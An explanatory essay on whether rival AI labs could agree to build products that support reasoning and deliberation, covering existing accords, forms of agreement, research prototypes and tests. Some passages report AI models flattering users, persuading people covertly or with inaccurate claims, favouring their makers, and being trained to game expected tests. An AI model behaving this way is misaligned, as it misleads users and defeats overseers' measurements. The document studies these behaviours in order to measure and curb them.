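# Agreements between AI labs on what their products are for, and whether they survive competition

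## What is an agreement on product direction, and do AI labs have one?

A few companies, known in the field as labs, build the large general-purpose AI models that people use to write, look things up and ask for advice. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) build models too, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

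A cross-lab agreement is an understanding between two or more competing labs about what each will do. It can be written or tacit, binding or not. A signed document counts, and so does one lab changing its conduct because it expects a rival to do the same. A company's promise about its own models, even a public one, does not count unless a rival's conduct depends on it.

Nearly all the joint promises AI labs have made so far concern safety. Labs could also agree on what their products are for, and in particular to build products that help people reason well, check claims and deliberate together. As of early December 2026, no published agreement commits the leading labs to any such purpose.

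### Safety, pace and direction

A lab's product direction is the set of uses it has in mind when it designs, trains and sells a product. Labs might agree on which uses their products should serve, just as they might agree on how safely they work or how fast they develop new models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains a typical safety clause. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories agreed to bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether their internal controls work.

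The clearest model for a clause on pace is still a proposal. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. A lab whose model fails would pause the work in question and notify the others, which would then pause related work. Everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place. Anthropic has described similar elements. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported the company's view that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs to agree, along with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who oversees it.

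Clauses on product direction are rarer, but the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains one. Seven companies promised to "develop and deploy advanced AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", with cancer prevention and climate change as examples. This is a promise about what to build, but it is so loose that it is hard to imagine a lab breaking it. A tighter clause, aimed at reasoning, might require each signatory to train its general assistant to give the strongest opposing argument whenever a user asks for a verdict on a disputed question. No group of labs has signed a clause like that.

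One rough way to tell agreements on safety, pace and product direction apart is to imagine a lab that sells only an AI companion, tuned to keep lonely people chatting for as long as possible. This lab could fully keep a safety agreement by hiring the auditor and a pace agreement by observing every pause, but it could not keep an agreement to make products that help people reason.

Some promises are borderline. In 2023 the same seven companies promised to develop watermarks or similar mechanisms so that users know when AI has generated something. That helps people judge what they are looking at, but a lab can watermark the output of any product, including the companion. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is harder to place. A lab could treat it as a safety fault, or it could see a flattering model as a product that works as intended because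 it pleases people.

Most of what we know about how AI labs keep promises to each other comes from safety commitments. Keeping a promise about audits is weak evidence that a lab would give up a popular feature.

### Epistemic support and deliberation tools

Epistemic support is help in forming accurate beliefs, for example by checking claims, showing uncertainty or presenting the best opposing argument. *Project ideas*, by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, lists more ambitious examples. An AI could search a user's stated opinions for contradictions, or make a vague claim precise enough to test. It could also learn to state many ideologies well enough to pass for a believer in each, so that a user could ask at any time how people on the other side would answer an argument.

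Finnveden wanted experiments on whether such tools help people answer hard questions. One reason to run them is that a tool that makes someone's beliefs more consistent could push a person who starts with a few firmly held errors further into them, a risk acknowledged in a footnote to the same piece.

A deliberation tool is a product that helps a group exchange reasons, understand disagreement and reach a considered view. It overlaps with epistemic support, but one person can use epistemic support alone, and success there means getting things right. People who use a deliberation tool may understand each other much better afterwards and still disagree about the facts. An agreement could cover either or both, but the signatories would need a different measure of success for each.

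### Where the idea comes from

The idea that AI developers might share a standard for what their systems tell people goes back at least to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a detailed proposal written mostly by researchers at the University of Oxford, with one from OpenAI. *Truthful AI* proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the day ought to have recognised as too likely to be false. The standard would become stricter as the technology improved.

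They chose truthfulness over honesty because it is easier to check. An inspector can check truthfulness by finding out whether a statement is true, but checking whether a system says what it believes requires knowing its beliefs. They also saw a loophole in honesty. If training rewards a false statement, a system could come to believe it and then pass the honesty test while repeating it.

Evans and colleagues proposed two kinds of institution to run such a standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements after it. Governments could set these up by law, or the companies could create their own standards and certifying bodies. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might capture whoever decides what is true and use that power for censorship or propaganda.

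The most important passage for agreements between labs in Evans and colleagues' paper is a short one on competition. A company may fear that meeting a high standard will put it at a disadvantage. That fear shrinks if every company in the industry has to meet the same standard, because compliance becomes an ordinary cost of business that firms pass on to customers. But some companies will find the change easier than others, and those that expect to lose by it may well oppose the standard. Evans and colleagues also thought standards would be easier to uphold while only a few developers had systems that could make plausible statements. They expected that period to be short, since other groups often replicated leading results within months.

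A truthfulness standard is narrower than an agreement on epistemic support because it sets only a minimum for what a system asserts. A product could meet it without helping anyone think.

Finnveden, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal, later came closer to the broader idea in *Project ideas*. One of its many suggestions is to go to the institutions that will supply the most widely used AI systems, chiefly the labs, and try to "push them to do better on epistemics". In practice this meant more effort on political neutrality, on getting models to say true things and cite sources, and on training methods that outsiders have good reason to trust. Finnveden also argued for moving early, while nobody yet knows which side a careful AI system would favour on many controversies and people of opposing views can still agree that a method is fair. Once they know the results, the side that dislikes them has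 a motive to call the method unreliable.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a follow-up by the same author, suggests ways to measure some of this. Independent evaluators could publish the share of a model's statements that they judge clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They could also check whether the model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, and run experiments on whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related matters with it. Any agreement would need measures roughly like these, or nobody could tell whether a signatory had kept it.

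Neither strand is an agreement between labs, or even quite a proposal for one. Evans and colleagues sketched possible regulation, some of it industry-led. Finnveden wrote for people looking for useful projects, who might press the labs one at a time. Competition is a reason to seek an agreement among the labs instead, because a lab may accept a burden that its rivals also bear when it would refuse to bear it alone.

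### Forms of agreement, and who could enforce them

The loosest written form is a joint public pledge, in which several companies publish the same promise. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made one in July 2023, in a joint statement reproduced in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Journalists, customers and employees can hold the companies to such a pledge by complaining or leaving. A consumer protection agency can sometimes act against a company that deceives its customers, but only if the promise is specific enough to be false.

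In a government-brokered commitment, officials call the companies together and announce the result. They can embarrass a company that backs out, buy from its competitors instead, or threaten legislation, but a court usually has nothing to enforce. The 2026 accord, for instance, creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

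Labs can also work through an industry body. The 2023 statement founded one, the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a body can set conditions for joining, and at its launch the Forum asked members to show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety". The harshest penalty it could impose would be expulsion, which is a weak threat when the body depends on its biggest members more than they depend on it.

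A technical standard is a written specification that a certifier can test a product against. People outside the labs can help enforce it, because the certifier can withdraw a certificate and large buyers can refuse products that lack one. Evans and colleagues gave the example of Apple, which might see an advantage in requiring certified truthfulness in its app store. Being kept out of the store would hurt a lab far more than bad publicity.

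The parties to a contract can themselves go to court, provided the contract is lawful and its terms create real duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the nearest case, an agreement the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so it is not obvious what would count as a breach.

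Finally, labs can match each other's conduct without signing anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Only the labs themselves can enforce this kind of arrangement, each by stopping its own cooperation if the other stops, so each has to be able to see what the other is doing. A lab can fairly easily verify that a rival has given evaluators desks and access badges. But a tacit understanding about product direction would depend on knowing things that are much harder to establish, such as whether the rival has quietly trained its model to flatter people a little more.

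### How the labs earn their money

Whether a lab would want to join such an agreement depends a good deal on who pays it. Labs have three main sources of income. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions for better versions of a chatbot. Businesses pay for staff accounts, or pay by volume to use a model inside their own software. Advertisers pay to reach the people who use a free product.

Sources of revenue differ from lab to lab. Anthropic relies mainly on business customers. OpenAI sells to individuals and businesses, and has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Google and Meta had enormous advertising businesses long before they had chatbots, and still get most of their revenue from advertising. A company that pays for a model to do its accounts mostly wants correct answers, while an advertiser wants an audience that comes back often and stays long. The same promise to challenge users'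 opinions could therefore cost some labs much more revenue than others.

AI labs also face pressure from investors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public and had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies that have to justify such valuations will scrutinize anything that might slow the growth of a popular product.

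### What the labs have agreed so far

Cooperation between labs became much more visible in the autumn of 2026, but on subjects other than product direction. OpenAI said it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) described that work as concerned with safety. The leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace of development in separate statements on a single day, but did not settle what "slow" would mean (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Academic work has a similar focus. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources for the sake of safety.

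An agreement on epistemic support or deliberation is hard to rule out, since two labs could have a private understanding. A few public agreements come close to being one.

- At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, about twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. That is a promise to stop a misuse, and it leaves open what the products should do for voters.
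- More than 60 organisations signed a pledge, announced by the White House (2025), to provide money, teaching materials, technology and training for AI education over four years. This does favour a particular use, though learning about AI is some way from reasoning well with its help.
- In February 2026 leading labs and Indian companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and to support evaluations in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Usage figures would show what people do with the products, which is useful to know before trying to change it.
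- Stanford University's industry-wide forum, in which companies put questions about AI agents to panels of ordinary people, used deliberation to advise companies and did not bind them to build tools for it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the one standing body in which these six rivals meet, may be the most informative case. In 2023 its founders gave it four objectives, one of which was to support applications that address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The Forum now lists its objectives as safety research, best practices, collaboration across sectors and information-sharing, all tied to safety and security. None of them concerns product direction, perhaps because the members found that security gave them enough to do.

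## What would AI products for better reasoning and deliberation do?

Researchers have proposed quite a few products that an agreement on reasoning and deliberation could cover, and have built some of them. Most of the evidence comes from their prototypes rather than from the assistants that labs sell. It bears directly on product direction, but none of it comes from a case where labs had agreed to build anything.

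### Adding context to claims

The most developed candidate grew out of Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes. The scoring algorithm favours notes approved by people who have usually disagreed in the past, so a simple majority is not enough for X to display a note.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) extends the idea to the whole web. An AI system would write a note on a questionable claim, backed by a longer report with sources. A second system would predict whether readers with different views would find the note helpful, and the browser would show it if so. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to correct the predictions. Forethought estimated the cost at roughly one to ten cents for a tweet-length item, which is trivial for anything that thousands of people read.

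AI systems already write notes on X. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer there for three months. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human notes. This advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, and it shrank faster on the right.

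X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. This is at least partly because of timing. X gives AI writers access to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes were rated slightly more helpful. These results measure what raters found helpful, and raters can approve of a well-written note that is wrong.

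The approach has still grown quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the notes that X displays broadly, while human raters still decide which ones appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok, a model from the AI lab xAI, drafts notes that contributors then rate and help revise.

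### Flagging rhetoric and tracking reliability

Notes suit claims that are plainly misleading. For subtler problems, Forethought sketches a highlighter that would work through a text sentence by sentence. It would identify the claims the text makes or implies and fetch the relevant passages from any works cited. Classifiers would then check for loaded language, selective quotation, misused statistics and similar moves. The tool would mark only problems serious and clear enough to be worth a reader's attention, with a one-line explanation for each. Writers could also use it before publication to check whether a cited paper supports a sentence.

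Cost is a bigger obstacle here. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences an hour. If the system calls a model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, Forethought expected that to cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that to read the news, but a newspaper might well pay to run the check once on an important article.

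A reliability tracker would rate people and organisations instead of texts. It would collect and date their public statements, then sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person or organisation did. Users would see a rating for each type of statement and could open it to inspect the individual judgments.

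Vague statements are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is that the tracker should average over the plausible readings. Pundits might protect their ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes, so the tracker would have to detect both. People with bad ratings might also sue.

Forethought mentions early prototypes but reports no trial of whether either tool reduces readers' false beliefs. The tracker looks much harder for a lab to promise than the other tool, because the lab would be publishing verdicts on politicians, some of whom regulate it.

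### Forecasting

A forecasting tool gives probabilities for future events, such as a 30% chance that a bill passes by June. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that automated research will improve forecasting tools more easily than most other tools for reasoning and deliberation, because developers can check their methods against outcomes and easily show customers a good track record.

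Testing an AI's forecasts by waiting for outcomes is slow, and testing it on past events is unfair if its training text already contains the answers. Developers can instead train models only on text written before a chosen date and ask them to predict what came next, but this doesn't help test forecasts about the distant future. And if many people trusted an AI forecaster, its forecasts could change the events it predicts, as a confident prediction of a bank run might start one.

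### Mediating a group discussion

The best-known deliberation tool is DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the tool with 5,734 people in the UK.

About five people take part without talking to each other. Each writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system runs a ranked-choice election on those predictions. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

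To compare the machine with people, the researchers asked one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered that person a bonus for every statement of theirs the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement over the amateur mediator's 56% of the time, a modest margin.

Groups were less divided after mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so that a three-to-two split scores 20 points and unanimity scores 100. The gap rose by about eight points in mediated groups, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% in its revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. Opinions still moved towards the majority overall.

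However, the machine did not check facts, so five misinformed people could agree on a well-drafted but misinformed statement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the original design had deliberately set aside the quality of information. They also warned that the method might produce bland statements in much larger groups. They suggested dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then merging the statements in stages, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

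*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for agreement may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that deliberation is supposed to be.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation on a task with a right answer. In the study, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so groups had to pool their facts to find the best one. The AI facilitator did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too early. With its help, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without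 it. It made no difference whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

That is a large improvement, but there were only 46 groups in each condition, so the margin of error is wide. The researchers also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and AI facilitation made unanimous votes much more common. Groups whose members got private messages shared hardly more of their private facts about the best candidate than groups without AI did (1.9 on average, against 1.7). Some of the gain may therefore have come from members going along with a majority that had already identified the best candidate.

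Simpler software may do much of this too. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. The platform manages the speaking queue and the agenda, nudges people who have gone quiet, and otherwise leaves the group to run itself. The paper reports a randomised trial in Finland in which opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in human-moderated discussions held in person, and in human-moderated discussions held by video.

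Participants may not notice much benefit from an AI facilitator, either. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants in groups dividing money between charities felt about as satisfied and as heard with a facilitator as without one.

A deliberation tool also needs people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but it is hard to see how it would improve the participants' own reasoning.

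### The same skills can mislead

An assistant that can explain the other side's case well can also argue for whichever side its maker prefers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

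Claims were less accurate when the models made more of them. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training some models to choose the most persuasive reply raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

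The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Another training method, which had models imitate successful conversations, improved accuracy by almost five points and barely affected persuasion. So the trade-off is probably not inevitable, and a lab that trains for accuracy need not expect a less convincing product. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

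Another limitation of the experiments is that participants have to talk about politics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes, but again in conversations that researchers had set up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

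Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. The covert effect seems to have been small mainly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's screen, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never saw it mentioned.

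This is reassuring about manipulation, but it also limits how much the beneficial products can help. An assistant that always offers the best opposing argument does nothing for someone who never asks it about politics. Labs could fully keep a promise to offer such arguments, and public debate might hardly change. But basic income is one fairly minor issue, and an assistant has many more chances to influence people on subjects they do bring up, such as their health or their money.

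### What a tester can measure

Forethought proposes a public set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtues, with rankings that journalists could use. The easiest of these virtues to quantify is calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true.

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, outputs a 90% probability of being right on each, and gets 72 right. It is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A tester can penalize this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.234. If the probability had been 72% every time, the score would have been 0.202.

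That second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A third model might also get 72 right, but assign a 95% chance to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and a 37.5% chance to the other 40, of which 15 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.122. An agreement that required only calibration would not distinguish between the second and third models, so a ceiling on the Brier score would be better. Harder questions raise every model's score, however, so the labs would all have to use the same test.

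A tester can check whether a model treats users of different politics consistently without knowing the correct answers. The tester asks the same question twice, once as a user who mentions voting for the left and once as a user who mentions voting for the right. The tone and examples may reasonably differ, but the facts and probabilities should not. Forethought calls this a flip test, and suggests also using it to catch favouritism towards a model's own maker. A tester could write a complaint about a chatbot, change only the name of the company responsible, and see whether the reply is more lenient when that company is the model's maker.

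A flip test can also detect sycophancy. The tester describes a quarrel between two flatmates, first as one of them and then as the other, without changing the facts. If the model sides with whoever is asking, it is flattering them. But a model can pass any flip test by giving everyone the same wrong answer.

For citations, a tester checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence. The second check takes judgment, and doing it by hand for thousands of citations would be slow. Automation has shown some promise on the related task of rating claims for accuracy, where the ratings from Hackenburg and colleagues' automated checker had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is probably good enough to compare two models over thousands of claims, but not to find a lab at fault over one answer.

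Forethought also suggests a stricter test for a "pedantic mode". The test would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and penalise the model for any that could be read as false. This would catch statements that are technically true but misleading. Labs will train for whatever tests they expect, so Forethought recommends varying the methods from time to time.

### Questions with no agreed answer

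None of these measurements shows whether a model gives good answers about the morality of eating meat or whether a computer could be conscious. Forethought points out that AI systems have become so good at programming partly because developers can easily check whether a program works. There is no such check for answers to philosophical questions. An explanation can feel satisfying without clarifying anything, and people are poor at telling the difference in the moment. If a lab trains its model on answers that people rate as helpful, the model may well become more persuasive without getting closer to the truth.

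Using AI systems as judges does not solve the problem, because a judge's subtle errors can carry over into the models that learn from it. The failure would not be obvious from outside, because users would be happy with the product and come to trust it. A tool that users trust early can be hard to displace even when a better one exists.

Two experiments give some reason to distrust users' satisfaction as a measure. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied 1,983 Americans in political conversations. Those who talked to an ally who disagreed with them, or an opponent who agreed, became less polarised, and the quality of discussion stayed the same or improved on objective measures. But they enjoyed the conversations less, which matters to a company that wants them to return. Most of the benefits disappeared within a month.

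The other experiment is also the most serious attempt to deal with the lack of an agreed right answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of AI models with that of deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups and questions experts, and organisers record their opinions before and after. People who disagree about the right answer might still accept that this is a fair way to change one's mind. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with six leading models about 65 policy proposals that earlier polls had covered.

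On average, the proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in conversations with the models. But the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, while the models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible explanation but did not test it. Participants rated the models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, but these ratings were a poor guide to the models' effects on opinion, which were nearly indistinguishable.

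A benchmark like this could flag a model that started pushing opinion in an unusual direction, especially one that suited its maker. But it would be a poor training target, because a model might depart from the poll by giving people better information, and because polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

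An agreement could set firm terms on a fairly narrow set of things. Labs could promise a maximum Brier score on questions with known answers, a limit on how far verdicts shift in flip tests, and a minimum share of citations that support the text. A promise to give the strongest opposing argument would be less firm. A tester can check whether the argument is there and ask people who hold the opposing view whether they recognise it as theirs, but those people may disagree about which of their arguments is strongest. Testers could measure almost nothing about a promise to help users think wisely about moral questions, so each lab would end up judging its own compliance.

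## How could rival labs steer their products together?

Labs could steer their products together in at least six ways. They could submit to the same public tests, adopt a common written standard for how models behave, agree on default settings, pool money or computing power for tools in the public interest, give up a source of income together, or consult the public together. Companies have seriously tried joint consultation, though without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nobody has seriously tried the other five for product direction, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on experience.

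### Shared public tests

Once a lab knows that outsiders will publish its model's results on a test of calibration or flattery, it has a reason to train the model to do well on that test. Each lab has to accept only that all of them take the same test, on the version of the model that customers get, and that somebody else publishes the results, without having to promise any particular feature.

Outside organisations could run the tests instead of the labs. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should focus on evaluating tools publicly. That could cost less than building a rival product, and it would still give the big developers a reason to improve their own.

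The nearest existing plan concerns safety. According to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Once it exists, adding a test for sycophancy would be a fairly small step technically.

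Persuading every lab to take the test would be harder. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body while the three labs were still discussing it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A test for flattery would probably affect Meta's advertising business more directly than a safety test does.

### A common written standard

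OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave and use it in training. A common standard would be a passage that every signatory put into its own document, such as a rule to give the strongest opposing argument on disputed questions.

A written rule can cover situations that no tester thought of, but it is also easier for labs to interpret differently. Two labs could train on the same sentence and end up with quite different models because each decides for itself which questions count as disputed.

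The truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues proposed is worth copying in one respect, which is that it applies only to what a system says, not to what happens afterwards. They considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, but an inspector would then have to trace a statement's effects far beyond the conversation, which is slow and expensive. A standard for epistemic support has the same problem, because an inspector can't easily check whether the user became wiser.

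### Agreed default settings

Labs might agree on defaults, the settings a product uses until the user changes them. For example, every new account could start with an assistant that presents opposing arguments, and users could switch this off. Since many people never open the settings menu, a default can affect far more conversations than an optional feature. It is also a milder restriction than a ban, because a lab could still provide a flattering assistant to anyone who asked for one.

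Anyone can check a default by opening a new account. But the lab also designs how users change the default, so it could technically comply with the agreement and still ask every user, in the first conversation, whether they'd prefer a friendlier assistant. An agreement on defaults would therefore have to limit how often a product may invite people to change them.

### Pooled money and computing power

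The labs could also fund new products instead of changing existing ones. Forethought thinks today's models could already support many useful reasoning tools that nobody has built, so the main shortage is of investment. As AI systems take over more research and design, a large computing budget will buy more of that work. Whoever has one will largely decide which tools exist, and the labs have more computing power than almost anyone.

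Forethought also points out that a builder's incentives affect a tool through thousands of small decisions about what to optimise, who gets access and what to charge. The organisations with the best incentives for this work rarely have the most money. A pool could help if the labs gave its resources to independent builders and stayed out of the design. It could also pay for data that takes human time to gather, such as a large collection of people's judgements about what makes a decision wise.

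But a lab could contribute generously and keep training its main assistant to please people. Pooling doesn't help people who use only ChatGPT or Gemini unless the labs also build the results into those products.

### A joint limit on income

Labs might instead agree not to earn money in certain ways, such as through advertisements inside answers or commissions on products an assistant recommends. This would remove a reason to build harmful features, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For example, a lab that earns nothing from clicks has less reason to train its system to win them. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system trained this way could learn to produce whatever falsehoods attract clicks, perhaps without its developers noticing.

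*Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examines the related problem of conflicts of interest in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments. It calls for a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy them, like the duty lawyers and trustees already owe their clients. Because this duty would be imposed from outside, it would not depend on rivals trusting each other.

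A limit on income is the bluntest of the six methods. It would affect labs very differently depending on their sources of revenue, and a pact among competitors about how they earn money would also be likely to attract competition authorities' attention. It would not end flattery either, because people are more likely to renew a subscription to an assistant they enjoy.

### Joint consultation: the Stanford forum

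Consulting the public changes products only if companies act on what they hear. The best case to examine is the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on AI agents, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025.

Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal were the first companies to join the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. Meta and Microsoft develop general-purpose models, and Cohere develops models for businesses. Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash are better known for business software, payments and food delivery. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, did not take part.

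The 503 participants were representative samples of the public in the United States and India. According to Meta, which has run similar forums with Stanford since 2022, Stanford and polling firms usually recruit the sample, and the organisers help with equipment, internet access and childcare where people need it. Participants then talk in groups of eight to ten on Stanford's online platform. They complete surveys before and after, as in the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a benchmark. For the 2025 forum, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for balance and accuracy.

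The organisers asked participants how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

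Both summaries give the direction of opinion but no before-and-after figures. For comparison, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reported that views in its own 2023 forum on chatbots moved by up to 20.5% on some questions.

An ordinary survey might have told the companies much of this. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the forum, surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. Deliberation seems to have added some detail about when people would be less cautious.

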